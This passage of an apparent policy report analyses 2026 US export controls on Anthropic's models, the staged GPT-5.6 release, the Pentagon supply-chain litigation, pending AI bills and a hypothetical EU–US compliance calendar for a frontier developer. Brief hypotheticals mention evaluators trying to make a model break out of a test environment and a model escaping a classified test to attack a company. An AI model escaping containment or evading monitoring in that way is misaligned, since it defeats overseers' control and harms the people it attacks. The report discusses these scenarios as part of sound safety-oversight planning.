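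Programming interfaces make the problem worse. Suppose a Boston bank builds a research tool on Fable 5 that sends questions from 500 analysts through one account. If one analyst is an Indian citizen on a work visa, any question could be an unlicensed export, but Anthropic sees only the bank's account. Automated agents that pass data to a model create the same risk. The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those who worked on the models.

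A developer could avoid a complete shutdown by serving only customers that verify every user. That might work for a few large organisations, but hardly for a service that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Because criminal penalties were possible, switching the models off was the safest way to comply.

### Eighteen days later

Mythos 5, the more capable version, returned first. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic provide it without a licence to a list of organisations. His letter said the company's talks with the government had produced "significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the exemption covered major American companies and government agencies, along with foreign employees of the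 listed organisations and of Anthropic. Officials could check a list of known organisations far more easily than the public users of Fable 5.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. His letter, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, records three undertakings by Anthropic:

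- to look for security risks in the models and address them
- to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to inform the government of malicious activity

The second undertaking has the widest reach because it covers models that did not yet exist. The published parts of the letter give no end date and do not explain what working with the government on a release involves. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the undertakings as given in exchange for lifting the controls. They may not amount to a formal legal condition, since Lutnick also relied on the department's own assessment that the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands had changed. In practice, the department can still send another letter if it is dissatisfied with Anthropic's conduct.

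### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, but at the government's request it first released the model to a small group of partners. Sam Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress.

Altman wrote that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked the government "picking the customers". In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' names with the government. It is therefore unclear whether officials chose the partners, could veto them, or were only told who they were.

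On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to launch the model broadly. OpenAI released it to the public the next day.

No official is known to have invoked a statute or threatened OpenAI with a penalty. The company could lawfully have refused, but it had to decide while Fable 5 was still offline. A two-week delay harms a large developer much less than having its best model withdrawn after customers have built products on it.

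### The supply-chain designation

Anthropic had already been in a separate dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked the company to accept "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

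On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it refused. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it, even for work unrelated to the military.

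A supply-chain designation normally protects government computers from suppliers that might sabotage or spy on them. Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts:

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
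| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in early December | Designation set aside | Designation in force, with a request for rehearing pending when last reported |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising the government, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had exceeded section 3252. She relied partly on the fact that, the day after the department finalised the designation, the official who had written its justification told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings are opaque.

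The majority in Washington read the 2018 law more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic says it cannot switch off a model the department is already using. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot keep using old versions forever. On free speech, they found that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

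Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covers deceptive sabotage, not a supplier that openly enforces its contract terms. She warned that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between obeying and being called a security threat. Thayer (2026) sides with the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute. Thayer argues that the California decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

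The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the model's use in defence work because the second designation stands, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. But Judge Lin found that Hegseth had no authority for the wider ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely,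 citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

This dispute is about what the military may do with a model, not about testing or release. It shows other developers how much a disagreement with the government can hurt them, but the department was not enforcing any of the duties in the June order.

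### The argument that this is licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. On this view, the government decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access, and when the public can have it. The controls on Anthropic also act as an implicit threat to every other developer.

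The Foundation for American Innovation, on the political right, reaches the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which describes the June order as "de facto involuntary licensing". The paper also complains that nobody knows the requirements, and that even the administration does not seem to know which safety measures would satisfy it. This second complaint may matter more to developers, since applicants under an ordinary licensing system at least know what to submit.

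The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department acted before officials could have set up the classified tests in the order, although the order gave the department only a consultative role in designing them. A developer that cooperates fully with the testing could therefore still receive a letter from a different part of the government.

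The administration's best defence is that the June controls were an emergency measure against a particular flaw. They covered only one of Anthropic's underlying models and ended after 18 days. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

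The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing does not change export law, so it helps the administration less than it seems to. Lutnick's letter did not violate the disclaimer, but the disclaimer does not protect developers from similar letters in the future.

The government's request for a limited release of GPT-5.6 is harder to explain as an emergency measure, because no official has publicly identified a flaw in the model. The request suggests that officials wanted a say over the model because it was very capable.

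OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Fable 5.1, with no reported export controls on either. These releases are only weak evidence against the critics, because a licensing system would also approve most applications. Settling the question would require knowing whether a developer has refused a government request and released its model anyway, and no such case is public.

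| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to give foreign nationals its two models | Lutnick's letters, seen by news agencies, and Anthropic's statement | Documented |
| Anthropic agreed to work with the government on future releases | Lutnick's letter of 30 June | Documented, but without detailed terms |
| OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI's announcement and Altman's post | Documented |
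| The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for broad launch | An Axios report | Reported, with no published decision |
| OpenAI agreed because of what had happened to Anthropic | The timing | Inferred |
| The Pentagon dispute influenced the export controls | The timing and poor relations; the administration's allies deny it | Inferred |
| Every new frontier model needs government approval | The two June cases | Inferred |

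The government has shown that it can stop or delay the strongest closed models of American companies, and at least two developers have adjusted their releases to its wishes. These documented facts are not enough to call the arrangement a "licensing system". Whether the government would use the same power against a company that openly refused is unknown, but that uncertainty may be reason enough for a developer to ask the government before a launch.

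The method also has a drawback for the government. President Trump's July 2025 export order encourages allies to buy complete packages of American AI. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to his administration, told Axios that abruptly cutting off all foreign users shows that officials no longer take that strategy seriously. A foreign hospital or bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to keep a second supplier.

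### Lost contracts and broken promises

The government can also punish a developer by no longer buying its products. After President Trump's post of 27 February, eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security, issued orders to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours. Judge Lin found those orders unlawful because they carried out a retaliatory directive. But she left the agencies free to end their contracts lawfully and the Defense Department free to choose its AI suppliers, so a developer that wins in court can still lose the government's business.

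A developer's federal contracts may be worth less than the business that depends on them. Anthropic told the California court that if the blocked measures returned, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100%, and it estimated its total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars. That is far more than the $200 million agreement at the centre of the dispute, because many companies that sell to the Pentagon also use Claude.

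Consumer protection law can make voluntary promises legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. The commission generally has to show that a company made a claim likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. It would have a strong case against a developer that advertised an independent audit of its safety controls but had never hired an auditor. State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own states' laws.

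The commitments in the Accord are harder to enforce this way. A promise to the president is not an advertisement, so the commission would have to show that customers heard it and cared. Some of the wording is also loose. A company that says it "will aim to" convene a board committee has not clearly lied if the committee never meets. A first offence usually leads to an order to stop the deception rather than a fine, and civil penalties follow if the company breaks the order. No deadline under the Accord has passed yet.

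Deception claims also give developers a perverse incentive to avoid publishing precise commitments, because a developer can be sued for breaking the commitments it publishes.

### What courts can review

Which court hears a company's challenge depends on the power the government used. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 supply-chain law has 60 days from the notice to petition the D.C. Circuit. A company challenges a section 3252 designation in an ordinary district court. Judges generally won't issue orders against the president, but they can forbid agencies to carry out an unlawful presidential directive, as Judge Lin did.

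Export controls are the hardest to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from most ordinary judicial review. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its statute. Anthropic could have used the letter of 12 June to support the second argument. In the letter, Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users in a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review finds this odd because his ban covered foreign nationals of every country and he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve.

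He also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. On 18 June, House members asked whether the department had first completed the consultation and public notice that the statute requires for identifying such technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler later answered that no review by other agencies was necessary, which shows that the department reads the law differently. No court has decided which reading is right.

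The Harvard Law Review describes the exception for published software as another plausible defence. That argument looks weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's servers, such as Fable 5, which millions of people could use but not download.

Anthropic complied instead, and the department withdrew the letter before any court ruled on it. A lawsuit now would probably fail because there is nothing left to undo. Short-lived controls can therefore escape court review even if they are unlawful, and a company that hopes to get its model back within weeks has good reason to negotiate.

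The California court blocked the section 3252 designation in March, within weeks of Anthropic's filing. The D.C. Circuit refused similar emergency relief on 8 April because it gave more weight to avoiding court interference with the supply of AI during a war than to "financial harm to a single private company". Judge Lin in California held that denying Anthropic a hearing before the designation was a serious error, but the D.C. Circuit majority considered the error harmless because the company had been able to respond afterwards.

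When a company agrees to an informal request, as OpenAI did, a court has almost nothing to review because there is no order to cancel. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce a private company into suppressing speech. A developer could try to rely on that ruling if officials threatened it, but it would have to prove the threat, persuade the judges that releasing a model is speech, and be willing to sue an administration whose goodwill it needs for its next release.

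### Bills that would add penalties

Several bills would replace some of this informal pressure with legal duties. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September, is the clearest on penalties. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. Companies that broke the standards could pay up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

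A daily rate makes the length of a violation important. The maximum for one violation would be:

30 days × $250,000 = $7.5 million

365 days × $250,000 = $91.25 million

The first sum would hardly affect a developer that earns billions, but the second might, particularly if the board found several violations at once. Losing a flagship model for 18 days would probably still hurt most large developers more than a month of fines, so the bill's main effect might be that companies know in advance what they have to do.

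The Senate had scheduled no committee vote on the bill by 8 October. In the House, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 has circulated as a discussion draft since June. It would set transparency and audit rules and block state laws on AI development for three years, but states could still regulate how people deploy and use AI. The Center for American Progress also names the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, both introduced by August, as early attempts to address the risks of frontier models and the government's power to restrict them.

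Despite the disputes of 2026, there is some agreement on that power. Conner's think tank wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a right for Congress to overrule him. On the day it shut down Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. The White House has meanwhile put more effort into overriding state laws than into writing federal duties.

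The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

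## Complying with both: one model followed through

A developer that sells in both the United States and the EU has to fit the two sets of demands into one release schedule. The example here is a hypothetical language model that an American company trained with 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP and that is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company keeps the weights private. It has signed the Code of Practice and the Accord, has a testing agreement with CAISI, and takes part in the voluntary framework under the June 2026 order.

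The company decides on the training run on 1 March 2027. It releases the model to American partners on 1 September, and to the public in both markets on 15 September. The dates below assume that the rules of December 2026 still apply.

### The calendar

In the table, "law (Code)" means that the AI Act imposes the duty and the Code supplies the deadline or the details. A developer that had not signed the Code would have the same duty but a less precise deadline.

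| Date | What is due | To whom | Law, contract or promise | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Article 52 notice | The Commission | Law | The Commission, which also publishes a list of systemic-risk models |
| 12 April | Safety and security framework, with a copy sent by 19 April | The AI Office | Law (Code) | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary |
| June | Question whether the model is covered | Federal officials | Promise | The developer and the government |
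| July | Access for CAISI's tests | CAISI | Contract | The developer and the government |
| July | Full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | The AI Office, through the Model Report | Law (Code) | The developer and evaluators, later the AI Office |
| 2 August | Start of government access, for up to 30 days | Federal officials | Promise | Officials, using a classified benchmark |
| August | Joint choice of trusted partners | Federal officials | Promise | The developer and the government |
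| 15 September | Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | Law | The AI Office and national authorities |
| 15 September | Downstream documentation | Companies building on the model | Law | Those companies |
| 15 September | Copyright policy | Kept in the company | Law | Staff, and the AI Office if it asks |
| 15 September | Training summary | The public | Law | Everyone |
| 15 September | Model Report, or an interim version with the full one by 6 October | The AI Office | Law (Code) | The AI Office in full, the public at most in summary |
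| 15 September | Transparency report under SB 53 | The public | State law | Everyone |
| First federal sale | Purchasing documents | The agency | Contract | The agency |
| No fixed date | Outside audit of safety controls | A board committee | Promise | The board |
| 15 March 2028 | Updated Model Report | The AI Office | Law (Code) | The AI Office |
| 15 March 2028 | Updated training summary, if the developer has used new data | The public | Law | Everyone |

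The September deadlines depend on when the developer places the model on the EU market. If even one partner is a European company, that date could be as early as 1 September, and the Model Report and the training summary would then be due two weeks before the public launch.

The developer may not have to make the March update to the Model Report. The Code waives it if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model within a month.

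Incidents have their own deadlines. If the developer learns on 3 November that its model has broken into a company's servers, it must send the AI Office an initial report by 8 November and an update by 6 December if the incident is still unresolved. California's deadline applies only if the break-in meets the state's narrower definition of an incident.

### Work that serves both sides

The developer can avoid the most duplicate work in capability testing. It can run its hacking tests once, on the version with the fewest safeguards, and use the results to write the Model Report, design the controls it promised in the Accord and decide whether to approach the government. These results cannot replace the government's classified benchmark.

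The developer may not be able to run its own tests during the government's review. According to Axios, the American framework limits employees' access to the model in that period. If that means the developer's employees, the company has to finish its tests by the end of July, as in the table, and cannot leave any for August.

One safety framework can serve several regulators. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, draws mainly on the Code and to a lesser extent on California's SB 53. Leading companies may already have written much of the text. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with relevant passages from the companies' public documents. The version for the AI Office must also explain how governments influence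 the company's release decisions, so this developer has to include a description of the American review.

Most of the security plan carries over too, since both sides want to prevent theft of the weights. But the Code calls for a register of every device and location that stores the weights, and if American officials hold their own copy, they may not want to reveal where a secure government facility keeps it. The developer would then need another way to account for that copy and would have to justify the method in the Model Report.

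One external assessment could satisfy both the Code and the Accord if the developer defines its scope broadly enough. The Accord, as Mascellino describes it, calls for an auditor or evaluator of the company's controls, while the Code calls for outside tests of the model. One firm could try to make the model break out of a test environment and then check whether the company's monitoring caught the attempt. But a small firm that earns most of its income from one developer's audit might not be independent enough for the Code.

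The contract also has to allow the outside evaluator's report to go to the AI Office, as far as existing confidentiality obligations permit, and the auditor's report to go to the board.

CAISI might be a convenient outside evaluator, since it would test the model anyway and does not need the developer's money, and the Code's definition of independence does not exclude government bodies. But according to De Mooy, the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments. If CAISI also stopped developers from passing on its findings, its tests would be of little use to the AI Office.

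### Work for one side only

The training summary, copyright policy and downstream documentation have no federal counterpart in the United States, though California's AB 2013 overlaps with the training summary. The summary needs the earliest start because the developer has to record how much its crawlers copy from each website while they are collecting the data, possibly long before March 2027. Those records would be difficult to rebuild in September.

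The EU has no counterpart to classified testing or to the US government's role in choosing early partners. The Code mentions staged access as a possible safeguard, but the developer chooses the users. The developer probably needs staff with security clearances for the US review, and they may be unable to tell their colleagues in Brussels what they learn.

### Classified results and the AI Office

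Suppose the government's test in August shows that the model can take over a certain industrial control system, and officials tell the developer's cleared staff. In September, the developer must send the AI Office every evaluation result relevant to the model's systemic risks.

The Code resolves part of this conflict by allowing redactions in a Model Report, but only where national security law requires them. American criminal law punishes unauthorised disclosure of classified information, so the developer can remove the finding. The developer cannot conceal the government's involvement as easily, because the report must explain whether outside input informed the decision to release the model. A request like the one OpenAI received about GPT-5.6 belongs in that explanation.

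Confidentiality terms are a weaker excuse than classification, because a nondisclosure agreement is a contract and the exception for national security laws probably doesn't cover it. The American framework may not bind developers to secrecy at all. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, the June order makes government access subject to nondisclosure requirements and intellectual property protection. This suggests that the terms are mainly meant to stop officials from leaking the developer's secrets, but the framework containing the details is unpublished.

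The developer can normally still share its own test results. American classification rules generally cover information the government owns, produces or controls. (Nuclear weapons design is an exception, since US law restricts that information even when a private company produces it.) If the developer's testers found the same weakness in July, the developer should be able to report it to the AI Office even after officials classify the government's finding.

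Incident reports are a bigger gap. The Code lets developers redact them only where EU law requires it, with no exception for US secrecy requirements. If the model escaped from a classified test and attacked a European company, the developer could face incompatible demands from the US government and the EU.

The Commission can also request information under Article 91 of the AI Act, which makes no exception for foreign secrecy laws. No public case shows how the Commission would respond if a developer cited such a law to refuse a request. The developer's best course is probably to tell the Commission that it has withheld information, as far as American law allows, and to offer unclassified tests of the same risk.

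### Sharing the model with foreign governments

Nobody outside the process knows whether the American framework limits a developer's freedom to show its model to other governments. In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The EU declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner still listed sharing with foreign governments as an open question.

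By 10 September, about six weeks after officials finished the framework, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The framework therefore does not seem to prevent all European access to American models, but it could still restrict access during the 30-day review, when a second government's findings might be most useful.

Export controls are a clearer obstacle, because under a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, the developer would need a licence before letting European officials use the model. The AI Act makes no exception for such controls, so the Commission could order access under Article 92 while American law forbade it. The developer could apply for a licence or withdraw the model from the EU, but either would delay the Commission's tests. This conflict has not yet arisen in public, because the June controls ended before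 the Commission's powers began.

Ropes & Gray warns that developers outside the United States may raise national security concerns in their own countries if they submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

### European access to Anthropic's Mythos models

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos to the US government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The firm calls this version Mythos 5, but it was Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out in June. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes five months of talks before the EU got access in September, so the talks must have begun around the April release.

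The June export controls interrupted that process. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ENISA lost access while some early testers, including the companies Dragos and Cisco, kept the preview version. It is unclear whether ENISA had tested anything by then, since the September reports describe its access as new. When the Commerce Department eased the controls on 26 June, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to certain American organisations, according to Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations* (2026).

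The Commission confirmed ENISA's access to Mythos 5 in September, according to The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026). Selected partners had first received the model three months earlier, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) noted.

American controls explain only part of the delay. They lasted 18 days, and the confirmation came about ten weeks after they ended. Anthropic may have been cautious about sharing a model with dangerous hacking skills, or the two sides may have disagreed about security.

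In the example, Europeans wait only two weeks longer than the American partners. The AI Office has known since March that the model was coming, but the developer doesn't owe the office a Model Report until the model reaches the EU market. If the partner stage lasted three months, as Europe's wait for Mythos 5 did, American organisations could spend that time repairing their systems before European officials saw any test results. Repairs to widely used software would also protect Europeans, but American partners have little reason to examine programs used mainly in European hospitals or town halls.

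European customers can also lose a model after its release. HSF Kramer reports that in June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order. Anthropic then changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on users' citizenship and nationality. If developers can verify nationality, they might respond to another order by cutting off only foreign users. Such a shutdown would harm the developer and American customers less, so officials would perhaps find it easier to order.

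Foreign businesses have few remedies. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over its loss of access, and HSF Kramer advises companies to prepare contingency plans. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that who may use frontier models is increasingly being decided outside open politics.

### American pressure on the EU's rules

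The US government has also tried to change European rules directly. In February 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs over foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. That April, the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the draft Code of Practice. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named Mistral among those that benefit from the American market.

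Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes and the rules for online platforms. The letter about the Code is the clearest example of pressure on the AI Act's duties for model developers.

The EU has publicly refused to bargain over its laws. In summer 2026, it sent a delegation to the United States to prepare a technology dialogue, which both sides expected to cover frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". But the EU had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, a week earlier, so it also has reasons to avoid a dispute.

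It is unclear whether American pressure affects enforcement. The July 2026 amendment left the duties on models in force, and the AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests the pressure has had limited effect. The first large fine on an American developer will be a harder test. Until then, the company in the example should treat the European dates as firm, because a trade agreement might reduce a future penalty but would not excuse a missing Model Report.

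### A smaller developer with open weights

Suppose an American start-up publishes a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 September 2027. Training used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model's licence meets the conditions of the EU's open-source exemption.

The EU AI Act requires the start-up to have two things by the release date, a copyright policy and a training summary. It has to update the summary by 15 March 2028 if it has trained the model on new data. It doesn't need to send an Article 52 notice, write a safety framework or appoint an EU representative unless the Commission designates the model as posing systemic risk.

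The United States requires even less. The federal framework excludes open models, the start-up has not signed the Accord, and its model is too small for SB 53. California's AB 2013 still requires a summary of the training data, which the start-up can prepare from the same records it uses for the EU. If it sells the model to a federal agency, it also has to supply the purchasing documents.

The start-up also avoids most of the large developer's conflicts. It has no classified results to withhold, and Europeans can download its model on the same day as Americans. Its main legal risk is copyright, because training that is lawful in the United States may still conflict with European opt-outs.

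If the start-up trained its model past 10^25 FLOP, it would lose the exemption and take on the systemic-risk duties. However, the Code lets small companies write a less detailed Model Report, assign risk oversight to one board member instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

The American duties could grow too, since officials said in August 2026 that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A 30-day review would be a heavy burden for a company without cleared staff or secure facilities.
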